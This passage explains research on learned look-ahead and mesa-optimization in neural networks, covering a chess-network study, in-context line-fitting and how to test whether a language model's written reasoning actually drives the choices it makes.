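Jenner and colleagues warned against drawing immediate conclusions about large language models from their results. Chess may favor look-ahead unusually strongly, and researchers know what good chess reasoning looks like, which makes it easier to recognize inside a network. They described earlier work showing that researchers can partly predict later words in a text from a language model's internal activity. That work used the equivalent of a probe without an intervention, since it had not focused on whether this information affects the word the model currently chooses.

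Jenner and colleagues also cited studies of networks that learn to run a learning algorithm on the examples in their input, such as fitting a line to a set of points. One of those studies calls this mesa-optimization. Fitting a line has a definite criterion, the size of the errors, so in that respect it may be closer to the 2019 definition than the chess network is. But the criterion measures only how well the network predicts the next value, so the network needn't have any preference about what happens in the world. Jenner and colleagues considered this process quite different from look-ahead.

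Many current language models also reason in writing before they answer. When a model lists three ways to repair a program and picks the one least likely to break anything else, the options and the criterion are both in the text. This is search in the ordinary sense, even though part of it happens in written words. The written criterion may not have determined the choice, because the network might have favored one option before it wrote anything, just as Leela's learned preferences can override its look-ahead. Researchers could test this with the same kind of intervention, by changing the criterion in the text, letting the model continue, and seeing whether it picks a different repair.
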